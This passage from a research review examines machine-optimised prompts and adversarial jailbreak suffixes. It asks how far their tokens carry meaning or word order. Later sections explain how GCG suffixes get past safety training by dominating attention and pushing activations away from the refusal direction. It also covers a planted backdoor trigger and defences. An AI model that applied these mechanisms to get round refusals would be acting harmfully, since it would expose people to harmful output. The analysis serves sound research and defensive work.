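The effect is weak, however. In 41% of cases the new token was no closer to the new output word than to the old one, and the original token was only slightly closer to the old word than to the new one. The test also covers only swaps that change a single output word, and most swaps change far more. Embeddings of single words may miss some links, such as those that depend on two prompt words together, so the true effect could be stronger. The researchers conclude that a prompt's effect comes at least partly from combining the meanings of its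 tokens, but in a way that looks nothing like the syntax of a natural language.

### Labels made in hindsight

The second piece of evidence is the researchers' own judgement. The four of them labelled 1,971 tokens from the optimised prompts for Pythia-6.9B, in random order, as important or unimportant for producing the continuation. The tokens they considered important had a median of 2 substitutes.

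The paper's main text gives a median of 15 for the unimportant tokens, but the table in its appendix gives 35. The higher figure is more likely to be right. The median for all tokens together is also 15, so if the important tokens fall well below that, the unimportant ones should lie above it.

The medians were 2 and 23 among language-like tokens, and 13.5 and 83 among non-linguistic tokens, so the labellers were not just choosing words over symbols. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four labellers agreed 63.3% of the time and at least three agreed 89.8% of the time. If each had labelled by coin toss, the expected rates would be 12.5% and 62.5%.

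But the labellers could see the continuation. One prompt contains "Croat", "Greece", "Catholics", "Delta" and "independently", and the output is "from the Greek Orthodox Church." "Greece" is clearly relevant once you know the output, but someone who saw only the prompt might expect a text about Croatia or an airline. The labels therefore show that people can explain an optimised prompt when they know its output, not that they can predict the output from the prompt. The labellers also wrote the study and knew what they hoped to find. A stricter test would show outsiders only the prompt and ask them to pick its continuation from several candidates.

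### Shared words and source words

Cherepanova and Zou had earlier looked for a direct link between prompt and target by counting the tokens that appear in both. They collected 800 target sentences, 200 each from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, corporate emails and a set of harmful strings. The search ran for 1,000 rounds for each target on each of four chat models. It started from 20 exclamation marks, so any related words in the final prompt came from the search.

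A prompt succeeded if the model's answer contained the target verbatim. Depending on the model, success rates ranged from 30% to 71% for the Wikipedia sentences and from 13% to 35% for the emails.

On average, about 2 of the 20 tokens in a prompt also occurred in its target. Cherepanova and Zou found no significant correlation between the number of shared tokens and success (0.06, p = 0.09). If the search worked mainly by copying words from the target, prompts with more shared tokens should succeed more often. Even if the correlation is real, it accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in success.

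Copying words from the target into the prompt may help little, as one failed prompt shows. The target was "Well it looks like Eric is now officially burden with an oppressive mortgage." The prompt contains "officially", "Eric", "now", "with an", "opp" and "mortorage", yet Vicuna responded with text about cleaning services.

The correlation could still understate the role of shared words. Short targets are easier to produce but have fewer tokens for a prompt to share, which would hide some of the benefit of sharing. A fair comparison would need targets of equal length.

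Counting shared tokens also misses words that are related but not identical. The prompt for "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States." contains "Minnesota", which counts, and "Road", which does not. Another target was "Moskva is the second and final studio album by Russian pop group Glukoza." Its prompt contains "Mosk", "finishing", "Russian", "Studio" and "zweiten", the German for "second". Vicuna wrote that Moskva was the second and final studio album by a different Russian band. This counts as a failure because the text does not match the target, although Vicuna got nearly everything from the prompt except the band.

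Some words in the prompts relate to the target's source instead of its content. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contain "Wikipedia", "ipedia" or "wiki", none of which appears in the targets. Prompts for headlines sometimes contain "news" or "title". The models were probably trained on a great deal of Wikipedia and news text, and Cherepanova and Zou suggest that such words exploit what the models learned from it. A word like "wiki" makes an encyclopaedic sentence more likely, whatever its subject.

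A news source named in the prompt can also show up in the output. The prompt for a headline about a crack in a wall at Manchester Airport contains "Liverpool Gazette", which is not in the target headline. After producing the headline, Llama 2 attributed the story to the Liverpool Gazette.

Two further experiments suggest that the prompts depend on associations the model already has. When the target was a string of random tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. Cherepanova and Zou also tried 60 sentences about Harry Potter on two versions of Llama 2, one of which had been further trained to forget the books. The search succeeded for 66% of the sentences with the ordinary version and 36% with the version trained to forget. In both experiments, the model also gave the harder targets a lower probability before any search, which may explain the results regardless of what the prompts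 mean.

Examples from other studies are just as mixed. Melamed and colleagues used their story model to search for a twin of "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." The result includes "Timothy", "display", "colours", "page", "beamed" and "show", but also "pear", "mitten" and "wipes". "Timothy" had the second-highest influence score, after the final exclamation mark. Like "Bob", it is a boy's name, and although the two aren't synonyms, a story could continue in much the same way with either.

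Nando Tezoh and colleagues give an example in which related words lead to the wrong answer. The intended answer was the racing driver Sebastian Vettel. One search method found a prompt with "championships", "tyres", "gearbox" and "Sebastian", followed by "Václav Adams". The listed answer is "Václav Adams", which the model apparently copied from the end of the prompt. Another of their prompts does lead to Vettel and contains the phrase "racing driver", but the search started from a readable question, so the phrase may be left over from that question.

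### Passages rewritten as noise

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make a stronger claim. They argue that a garbled text can preserve the meaning of a whole passage and that models other than the ones used in the search can recover it. Their search looks for a string $x$ from which several models can reconstruct a readable passage $S$:

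$$S'=\arg\max_{x}\sum_{M}\sum_{t}\log P_M(S\mid x,t)$$

Here $M$ ranges over the models and $t$ over instructions, such as a request to translate the string into natural language. The researchers call the resulting string $S'$ the unnatural version of $S$. They used Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B for the search.

The target is thus the original passage, but in their main test the researchers gave a model the unnatural version and asked a question about it in plain English. A string that only triggered one exact text would be little help in answering the question.

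They used two sets of 100 passages. The first contains short statements about companies and people that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had invented so that no model could already know the answers. For example, one states that EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative, and the questions ask which company did so and what it launched. The second contains easy arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions.

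The researchers compared the unnatural versions with two baselines. One was the original text. The other was the same text with its words shuffled and exclamation marks or similar characters inserted at random, which was also the starting point of the search. The scores below are average shares of correct answers:

| Questions and models | Original text | Shuffled text with noise | Unnatural version |
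|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, two search models | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Invented facts, five other models | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic, two search models | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Arithmetic, five other models | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The search did not use the five other models, so their results show how well the strings transfer. On the invented facts, the unnatural versions closed an average of about 60% of the gap between the shuffled text and the original, but results varied widely between models. Llama-3-70B answered 93% of these questions correctly and Llama-3-8B only 63%.

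Shuffled text already does fairly well on the invented facts because the questions can be answered with little more than a keyword. If a passage names only one company, a model can answer "EcoGardens" without working out how the words fit together. Duan and colleagues added the arithmetic problems for this reason. One begins "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." To count the arms, a model has to multiply 7 by 5 and add 14. If it recovers the three numbers but not what each refers to, it could just as easily multiply 7 by 14 and add 5. On these problems, the unnatural versions scored twice as high as the shuffled text but closed less than half of the gap between it and the original.

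Duan and colleagues explain the results by keyword extraction. In their account, the model largely ignores the noise, picks out the relevant words and uses the question to work out how they relate. To test the extraction step, they removed each token in turn and measured how much this changed the model's final internal state at the last position. With Llama-3-8B on the arithmetic problems, removing tokens from the original passage mostly had a larger effect than removing the added ones.

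For the second part, they compared the model's internal states for the unnatural and the original passage. The states became more similar as the model read the question, especially at words related to the passage. This is weaker evidence, because the question is identical in both cases and could by itself make the states more similar.

The main objection to the study is that the search begins with all the words of the original passage, so finding them in the result is unsurprising. The unnatural version of the starfish problem still contains "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all three numbers. A model that uses these words is processing ordinary English with noise around it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether strange tokens have a hidden meaning. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that original words inevitably remain. They report much worse results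 when they started without those words and excluded them from the search, but give no figures.

The objection does not explain why the unnatural versions beat the shuffled text, which also contains the original words. The search must have added something useful. It may have moved some words back into a helpful order, repeated important ones or replaced distracting noise. It also seems to have used translations in places. The string for the EcoGardens passage includes "nouvelles", French for "new", and "packstoff", which looks like a German word for packaging material.

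For another baseline in the study, the researchers kept only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens in each arithmetic problem, with or without random tokens in between. Models answered at most 28% of these problems correctly, compared with 41% to 75% for the unnatural versions. But in the starfish example, even the version with 70% of the tokens omits the number 14, so a model could solve it only by luck. The comparison therefore shows that the unnatural versions keep necessary information, but not that they encode it in a special way.

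Duan and colleagues also trained three base models on 1,000 instructions rewritten in unnatural form, with the answers left in plain English. These models did about as well as models trained on readable versions of the same instructions, winning between 47% and 52% of head-to-head comparisons. The starting-point objection applies here as well, and models can also learn a good deal from the answers alone. On a second benchmark, Llama-3-8B scored 0.557 after training on the readable instructions, 0.547 after training on the unnatural ones, and 0.499 after training with random tokens in place of the instructions.

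### What "loosely related" means

The word "related" covers several different links between a prompt and its output. These examples come from the prompts of Rakotonirina and colleagues and Cherepanova and Zou:

| Link | In the prompt | In the output |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | forests, habitats | species of birds and mammals |
| Similar meaning | Road | street |
| Translation | zweiten | second |
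| Shared spelling | TER | Terre Haute |
| Kind of source | wiki | the first sentence of an encyclopaedia article |

Only the first three are linked by meaning in the usual sense. "TER" probably helps because it resembles the beginning of a name, and "wiki" because of where such sentences usually appear. A method that compares word meanings could easily miss both.

The relation is also only a tendency. In many prompts, some tokens are related to the output while others have no visible connection with it. Related words don't guarantee the output either, as the failed mortgage prompt shows. "Loosely related" therefore doesn't mean that an optimised prompt is a paraphrase or coded summary of its output.

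How closely a prompt's meaning must be tied to the output may depend on how specific the effect has to be. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), a language model wrote gibberish prompts made mostly of digits, punctuation and odd clusters of consonants, with just enough English to fix the format of the answer. On difficult multiple-choice questions, these prompts raised or lowered accuracy at least as well as coherent but irrelevant prompts, but they failed to make models always choose option A. The paper concludes that such a specific effect requires coherent language. This doesn't hold as a general rule, because optimised prompts can produce exact sentences without being coherent. However, those prompts were selected by a search for one exact output, and the gibberish was not.

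Even where the link is clear, recognising it after reading the output is easier than predicting the output from the prompt. "Forests" and "habitats" fit a sentence about birds and mammals, but they would fit one about logging, climate or national parks equally well. From the prompt alone, a reader might guess the general subject, but seldom what the model will write about it.

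## How much word order and grammar is left?

When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens in machine-optimised prompts, the output nearly always changed almost completely, even when the last token stayed in place. They had expected the earlier tokens to work in almost any order, like a list of related search terms. The result shows that the order of those tokens matters, but not that it is grammatical.

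### The shuffling test

The researchers put the tokens of each pruned prompt into random order ten times and recorded what Pythia-6.9B wrote each time. They either shuffled all the tokens or left the last one where it was. They then compared each new continuation with the original one using BLEU, the word-overlap score from their replacement test:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of words in the new continuation that also occur in the original, and $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ are the same shares for runs of two, three and four consecutive words. Standard BLEU also penalises short outputs, but the researchers dropped that penalty. If there are no matches of a given length, a small number replaces the zero so that the whole score doesn't become zero.

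In one case from the replacement test, "the establishment of a police force." became "the appointment of a police magistrate." If the full stop counts as a word, the new text shares 5 of its 7 words, 2 of its 6 pairs of adjacent words, 1 of its 5 triples and none of its 4 runs of four. Replacing the zero count with 0.1 gives a BLEU score of 0.19, as in the paper. BLEU is thus harsh, since two phrases with the same structure and a similar topic score less than 0.2.

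The average scores after shuffling were much lower:

| Pruned prompt | All tokens shuffled | Last token kept in place |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Wikipedia passage | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The results show that the continuation depends on the order of the prompt's tokens, and that the last token is not the only one whose position matters. If the model treated the prompt as a bag of words, in which only the choice of words counts, every order would give the same continuation and a score of 1. If only the last token's position mattered, the scores in the right-hand column would be close to 1.

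Keeping the last token in place helped a little. The difference was statistically significant for the optimised prompts of all six models, although the highest average, for Pythia-12B, was only 0.09. The difference was still significant when the researchers used shuffles that kept some other token in place as the comparison, so moving one fewer token doesn't fully explain it.

Optimised prompts score slightly higher than natural text in the table, but both scores are too low to tell which tolerates shuffling better. With the same smoothing as in the police example, a nine-word continuation that has nothing in common with the original scores about 0.01, and one that shares only the full stop scores about 0.02. Averages of 0.02 and 0.03 therefore mean that almost nothing of the original survived in either case.

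After pruning, the optimised prompts average about 8 tokens and the passages about 15. A random shuffle leaves each neighbouring pair intact with a probability of about 1 in 8 in the optimised prompts and 1 in 15 in the passages, so it disrupts the passages more.

### Order without grammar

An optimised prompt may depend on the order of its tokens without having any grammar, just as a telephone number stops working if you shuffle its digits. The search tested the tokens in one particular arrangement and kept those that worked there, so nothing made the prompt robust to other arrangements.

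Shuffling tokens can also break words apart, because many tokens are only pieces of words. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that this could explain the low scores, since the prompts may contain short sequences that have to stay together, even if the prompt as a whole has no syntax.

Two studies of other kinds of text show how much the unit of shuffling can matter. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined a harmless trigger that the developers of Gaperon-8B had planted in the model's training data. The trigger is three Latin words (nine tokens) that make the model switch from English to French. It worked 98.9% of the time in its usual word order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders. Complete reversal lowered the rate to 69.8%. When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens across word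 boundaries, the parts of the model that normally recognise the trigger had almost no effect.

Kulumba and colleagues propose a mechanism for this. The model's early layers seem to assemble each word from its tokens, which requires the tokens to be in the right order. These layers then add the three results at the last position, where their order does not affect the sum.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, found a similar contrast in readable text. They had three models solve competition mathematics problems, shuffled the reasoning that each had written, and then made the model answer at once on the basis of the shuffled text. The percentages of correct answers were:

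| Model | Original reasoning | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78% | 78% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 62% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89% | 90% | 16% |

The reasoning usually states the answer somewhere, so a model may only have to find it among the shuffled words. The result also doesn't hold for every task. When the models had to write a computer program from their reasoning, shuffling the words reduced OLMo's success rate from 56% to less than 1%.

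Neither study used optimised prompts. The Latin trigger worked because the model had learned it in training, and it only had to change the output's language, whereas the Pythia prompts had to produce an exact sentence. But both studies show that a prompt's effect can collapse when its tokens are shuffled, even if its whole words can be reordered fairly freely. A cleaner test would shuffle only whole words in optimised prompts. The story model that Melamed and colleagues trained would suit this, because every token in its vocabulary is a whole word.

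Rakotonirina and colleagues found some direct evidence of local order. They looked at neighbouring pairs of tokens that occur in the Pile in at least one order, leaving out the last position of the prompt. In 60.5% of these cases, the order in the prompt was the more common one in the Pile. Random order would give about 50%.

The tendency is modest, since two pairs in five are in the less common order. It also applies only to a minority of the prompts' pairs, because most never occur in the Pile. A common order doesn't have to be grammatical, either. "Railroad serves", from the prompt about Terre Haute, could be the subject and verb of a sentence, but two fragments that together spell a word would count in the same way. The figure therefore supports the idea that the prompts contain short natural sequences, some of them perhaps phrases, but it doesn't show any structure connecting them.

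### Are optimised prompts more order-sensitive than ordinary ones?

Earlier studies used measures that were less likely to reach the bottom of the scale, but they disagree about the answer.

Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, concluded that optimised prompts depend more on word order than handwritten ones. They used AutoPrompt to find ten-token prompts that helped RoBERTa judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On CommitmentBank, a small set of such questions, shuffling the prompt tokens lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%. Deleting seven of the ten tokens was about as harmful, lowering accuracy to between 51% and 58% depending on which tokens were deleted. With a handwritten prompt, shuffling lowered accuracy only from 95.1% to 92.7%.

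However, the handwritten prompt was a poor baseline. Apart from the two sentences under test and the blank, it consisted of a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma. The researchers had also trained RoBERTa further on 200 examples with this prompt, whereas they left the model unchanged for the optimised ones. Deleting all three marks hardly affected accuracy on CommitmentBank, so it's unsurprising that their order mattered little. On MNLI, a larger set of the same kind, both types of prompt lost about a tenth of their accuracy, but the optimised prompts had started at only 37.7%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

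In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) used five-token AutoPrompt prompts to retrieve facts, such as a person's place of birth. Shuffling the tokens cut accuracy from 50.1% to 11.5% with BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored 26.9%. The researchers shuffled prompts made with each of three models alone, and these kept between 23% and 36% of their original accuracy.

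In the same 2023 study, Rakotonirina and colleagues suspected that dependence on order reflects quirks of a particular model, so they had one model propose tokens and another choose among them. Pairing BERT with Google's T5 produced the prompts that transferred best to other models. These prompts kept 28% of their accuracy after shuffling, compared with 23% for prompts made with BERT alone. But the results varied by six or seven percentage points from one shuffle to another, and prompts made with T5 alone kept 36%, so the lower dependence on order may come from T5 rather than from combining models. The researchers also noticed that some prompts read a little like sentences. One places "teaches modelling frescoes downtown in" between a person and a place, which is odd but close to grammatical.

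That study did not shuffle natural prompts for comparison. Melamed and colleagues did so in their evil-twins paper. They shuffled both the natural prompt and its twin, and used KL divergence to measure how far each had moved from its own original behaviour. The prompt that moved further counted as the more order-sensitive one. The table shows how often this was the natural prompt, out of 100 pairs for each model:

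| Model | Start of the search | Natural prompt more order-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, seven sizes | arbitrary tokens | 100% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-4 sentence | 97% |
| Gemma-2B, chat version | GPT-4 sentence | 84% |
| Gemma-2B, chat version | arbitrary tokens | 63% |
| Vicuna-7B | arbitrary tokens | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | GPT-4 sentence | 39% |
| Mistral-7B, chat version | GPT-4 sentence | 25% |

Melamed and colleagues conclude that how much word order matters depends on the model family. For Vicuna, they report no significant difference between the twins and the originals, but the 95% interval for twins that began from a GPT-4 sentence runs from 29% to 48%, which suggests that these twins were slightly more sensitive to order. The starting point had no consistent effect across models, as twins that began from a GPT-4 sentence were more tolerant of reordering for Gemma but less tolerant for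 Vicuna.

The split may depend more on training than on model family. For Pythia and Phi-2, which are base models, the natural prompt was almost always the more sensitive one, while the results for the chat models are mixed. The table covers too few families to separate the two explanations.

The Pythia results and the BLEU scores can both be correct, even though the BLEU scores were almost the same for both kinds of prompt. Once the exact continuation is lost, BLEU changes little as the output moves further from the original, whereas KL divergence keeps rising. Shuffling may affect natural text more because it garbles a fluent sentence, while a twin is already garbled.

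The studies consistently show that shuffling harms optimised prompts, but they don't show that these prompts are generally more sensitive to order than ordinary language. The clearest evidence for that comes from a comparison that used three punctuation marks as its example of ordinary language.

### Pair statistics and perplexity

Cherepanova and Zou looked for order in a different way, by joining their prompts for Llama 2 into one long text and calculating its conditional entropy. This is the average uncertainty about a token when the preceding token is known:

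$$H(Y\mid X)=-\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the share of neighbouring pairs in which $x$ is followed by $y$, and $p(x)$ is the share of tokens that are $x$. If "Los" were always followed by "Angeles", that pair would add nothing to the sum. Unlike next-token entropy, this quantity depends only on token counts in a text, not on a model's predictions.

| | Optimised | Random tokens | Natural |
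|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional entropy | 13.08 | 13.35 | 12.06 |
| Figure given as average perplexity ("PPL") | 11.73 | 11.56 | 4.10 |
| Perplexity if that figure is mean NLL | about 124,000 | about 105,000 | about 60 |

The optimised prompts have lower entropy than random tokens, by about a fifth of the gap between random and natural text. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign of "a certain degree of order". The difference is much larger than the variation between samples of the prompts, but it may not come from the order of the tokens. Text that uses some tokens often is easier to predict even when thoroughly shuffled, and these prompts do repeat tokens such as "wiki". A repeated opening may also lower the entropy of the natural prompts, since natural prompts elsewhere in the paper all begin with "Repeat this sentence:".

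The values also look too high for conditional entropies. The study's 800 prompts of 20 tokens contain about 16,000 neighbouring pairs, so the entropy of the pairs cannot exceed log₂ 16,000, or about 14 bits, even if every pair is different. Conditional entropy is this pair entropy minus the entropy of the first token in each pair. For random tokens it should be less than one bit, because most tokens occur only once or twice in such a small sample and nearly determine the next token. The published figures may therefore be pair entropies, without the subtraction. In either case, comparing the prompts with shuffled copies would show how much of the difference is due to order.

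The row labelled "PPL" also needs correcting, because it seems to report mean NLL instead of perplexity. A perplexity of 11.56 would mean that random tokens were as predictable as a choice among about 12 equally likely options, which is impossible for random draws from a vocabulary of 32,000. The mean NLL for such draws has to average at least ln 32,000, or about 10.4, so 11.56 is plausible. Another table in the paper seems to use the same convention, since it gives "perplexities" below 1, the minimum for a true perplexity.

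By this measure, Llama 2 predicts the optimised prompts about as poorly as random tokens. The difference between 11.73 and 11.56 is well within the variation the paper reports. Natural prompts are far more predictable, with an NLL per token more than seven units lower.

A model can process optimised and random strings differently even when their perplexity is equal. Cherepanova and Zou also plotted Llama 2's internal state at the last token of each prompt, and optimised, random and natural prompts formed separate clusters. In the Vicuna models, the optimised prompts lay between the other two groups. However, related words could produce the difference between optimised and random prompts without any grammar.

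### Why most random changes break a prompt

Small changes usually broke the prompts, which suggests that their tokens have particular roles. Cherepanova and Zou found that randomly deleting or replacing one token broke over 70% of their prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Moving tokens around did slightly less damage, but rearranging four of the 20 still broke over 95%.

This is compatible with the many harmless substitutes in the Pythia prompts, because Rakotonirina and colleagues searched for those substitutes instead of picking replacements at random. On average, only about 3% of their candidates left the output unchanged, so a random replacement would usually change it.

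By that measure, the Pythia prompts are even more fragile than those for Llama 2 and Vicuna. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Rakotonirina and colleagues had already pruned their prompts, so each of the remaining eight or so tokens was necessary, whereas a 20-token prompt may contain unnecessary ones. They also required the continuation to stay exactly the same, while Cherepanova and Zou accepted any answer that contained the target. Finally, Pythia is a base model and the others are chat models, which may respond differently to damaged input.

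The 97% failure rate after removing all punctuation is poor evidence that the prompts have sentence structure. Punctuation marks structure in ordinary English, but the published prompts for Llama 2 are full of brackets, braces and backslashes in arrangements that resemble broken program code or web markup.

This fragility probably has more to do with the search than with language. GCG looks for one string that makes the target probable, and its objective doesn't favour strings that still work after small changes. Some defences exploit this by altering a prompt before it reaches the model.

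## Do these findings hold for strings that break safety training?

The studies that examined optimised prompts token by token used harmless targets and prompts made up entirely of optimised tokens. An adversarial suffix, by contrast, follows a readable request and usually only has to make the model begin by agreeing. Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time to see whether their meaning mattered, but the main studies of suffixes have not repeated that test. Those studies examine how suffixes act inside the model, and the mechanisms they describe do not require the suffix to be related in meaning to the output.

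### The request already supplies the topic

For a request $r$, a suffix $s$ and a target $t_1,\dots,t_m$, the search minimises

$$-\log P(t_1\mid r,s)\;-\;\sum_{i=2}^{m}\log P(t_i\mid r,s,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the target has ten tokens, "Sure" and then nine that repeat the request. A safety-trained model might give "Sure" a probability of 0.0001 and each of the nine a probability of 0.9, since repeating the request is easy once the answer has begun with "Sure". With these invented figures, the NLL is 9.21 for "Sure" and 0.95 for the other nine tokens combined. About nine tenths of the loss comes from a word unrelated to the topic, so adding topical words to the suffix can lower the loss very little.

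Without the request, the nine topical tokens would be much less probable. At a probability of 0.01 each, they would add 41.4 to the loss, and the obvious way to reduce that is to add words about the topic to the prompt. This may be why keywords turn up in whole optimised prompts, but it gives no reason to expect them in suffixes. Suffixes could still contain keywords if they work through meaning, for instance by making the request look like part of a harmless document.

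The words in a suffix can be unrelated. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports making 100 suffixes for Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small open model, and finding one that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. It contains "Readers", "footnote", "astronomers" and "hilarious" among brackets and scraps of code. But the paper chose this suffix because it worked so widely, and would probably not have chosen one tied to a single topic.

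Individual tokens in a suffix may still matter. *Mask-GCG* (2025) classifies about 83% of them as high-impact and finds that about 7.5% can be removed. That share is closer to the 4% for OLMo-7B-Instruct in the pruning study than to the 19% for Pythia-6.9B.

### Harmful text from whole prompts

The harmful strings that Cherepanova and Zou used as targets are a case in between. They come from a collection called AdvBench and include threats, profanity and discriminatory remarks, but the optimised prompt had no readable request beside it. The table shows how often the search succeeded for these strings and for the harmless targets:

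| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

Harmful strings were the easiest targets for all four models, although the developers had trained them to avoid such text. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that safety training may not extend to prompts unlike those used in training.

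Their probability measurements support this for the Llama models. When a plain English prompt asked Llama-2-7B to repeat the target, the harmful strings had the highest average NLL per token of the four sets, at 2.5 compared with 1.9 to 2.3 for the others. With optimised prompts, they had the lowest, at 0.48 compared with 0.60 to 1.02. Llama-2-13B showed the same reversal. The models resisted harmful text only when the instruction was readable. But the figures for optimised prompts may be too low, because they seem to cover only the prompts that succeeded.

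Differences in perplexity or length could also explain the success rates. Cherepanova and Zou found that the harmful strings and the Wikipedia sentences had the lowest average perplexity of the four sets, which would make them easier to produce regardless of content. However, they saw this link between perplexity and success only when they compared whole sets, with no clear trend among individual targets. They also did not match the sets for length, and short targets were far easier to produce than long ones. With 200 targets per set, the six-point gap for Vicuna-13B could also be due to chance. The results are good evidence that harmful content gave the models little protection against garbled prompts, and weaker evidence that it made the search easier.

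They are also weak evidence about suffixes, which are added to a request that already states the subject. A whole prompt for a harmful string has to supply the subject itself, as a prompt for a Wikipedia sentence does, so the keyword findings from harmless targets could well apply to it.

### Suffixes that dominate attention

A suffix optimised for one request often works on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small Google chat model, each for a single harmful request. It then combined the suffixes with 741 harmful requests, making nearly 900,000 prompts, and graded the answers with a trained classifier. Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest succeeded on between 20% and 60%. Words about one request's topic could hardly explain how the strongest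 suffixes succeeded on hundreds of requests about other topics.

Most suffixes still failed on most requests. In a smaller comparison by the same researchers, ordinary GCG suffixes worked on an average of 11% of requests for Gemma2-2B, 35% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Many of these suffixes may have failed because they were weak, rather than because they were tied to a topic.

To find out how the suffixes work, Ben-Tov and colleagues looked at the tokens that chat software inserts between the user's text and the answer. In 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked the model's attention from these tokens to the suffix, and nearly all the attacks then failed. Blocking attention to the suffix from other parts of the text only occasionally stopped an attack.

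The suffix does more than produce the word "Sure". When the researchers started the answer with an agreeing phrase themselves, blocking the same route still stopped most of the attacks. They also copied the attention output at the inserted tokens from a successful attack into a failed one on the same request, which made the failed attack succeed in most cases.

They measured the strength of this effect with a dominance score. At each layer, attention gives the last position before the answer a sum of vectors, one from each earlier token. If $y_i$ is the vector from token $i$ and $y$ is the sum of them all, the dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

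$$D_T=\frac{\big\langle \sum_{i\in T}y_i,\;y\big\rangle}{\|y\|^2}.$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose there are only two dimensions, and the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request contributes (0, 1) and nothing else contributes. The total is (3, 2), so the suffix has a dominance of 11/13, or about 0.85, and the request has about 0.15. The score depends on a group of tokens' share of the total, not on what the tokens mean.

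Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text, including random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks, on 30 harmful requests. The dominance of GCG suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of the others, and the contribution of the request almost disappeared. The score covers only the last position before the answer. The model can attend to the request again as it writes each later token, so the answer can still stay on topic, as it must to succeed.

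Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance. Among 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at layer 20, one of the layers where the link was strongest. That leaves about 70% of the variation in rank unexplained. The relation also held among prompts the model refused, so it isn't just a side effect of successful attacks.

A defence built on this finding is further evidence that the mechanism matters. Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the inserted tokens, without marking which part of the text was the suffix. On a test set where attacks had succeeded 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% for Gemma2-2B, 16% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most about two percentage points.

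Attention dominance may not explain how optimised strings work in other positions. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) measured how much attention the output tokens paid to each part of the prompt in five open models. When the optimised tokens came before the request, most layers still attended mainly to the request, even in successful attacks. This measure differs from the dominance score, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one, but it suggests that a string can break safety training without dominating attention in this way.

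### Suffixes that push the model away from refusal

Refusal has a fairly simple representation in a model's internal activations. Researchers find the "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the model's activations can make it refuse harmless requests, and removing it can stop the model from refusing harmful ones.

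In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested whether this direction predicts which suffixes work on new requests. For each of four chat models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful questions, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 questions, or 990,000 combinations per model. Some suffixes failed on the question they were made for but worked on others.

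The researchers measured three quantities for each combination:

- The question's alignment with refusal is how far its activation, without a suffix, points along the refusal direction.
- The suffix push is the drop in that alignment when the suffix is added. If $a_r$ is the activation for the question, $a_{r,s}$ the activation with the suffix and $v$ the refusal direction, the push is $\langle a_r,v\rangle-\langle a_{r,s},v\rangle$.
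- The orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions.

They also measured how similar the question was to the one that the suffix was made for. The table shows how strongly the three quantities predicted success when combined in one statistical model, and how much of the variation in success they explained. The last column gives the share explained by similarity in a separate model:

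| Model | Suffix push | Alignment with refusal | Orthogonal shift | Explained by these | Explained by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.05 | −1.29 | 0.29 | 69% | 4.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.45 | −4.85 | −0.78 | 50% | under 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.61 | −1.38 | −0.28 | 59% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.06 | −0.18 | 0.53 | 19% | 0.8% |

The first three columns of numbers show the change in the log-odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. If the other quantities are average, such a rise in suffix push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 for Qwen and about 3 for Llama 3.2. Push was the strongest predictor for every model except Vicuna, where the question's alignment with refusal mattered more. The effect of the orthogonal shift was smaller, and was positive for some models and negative for others.

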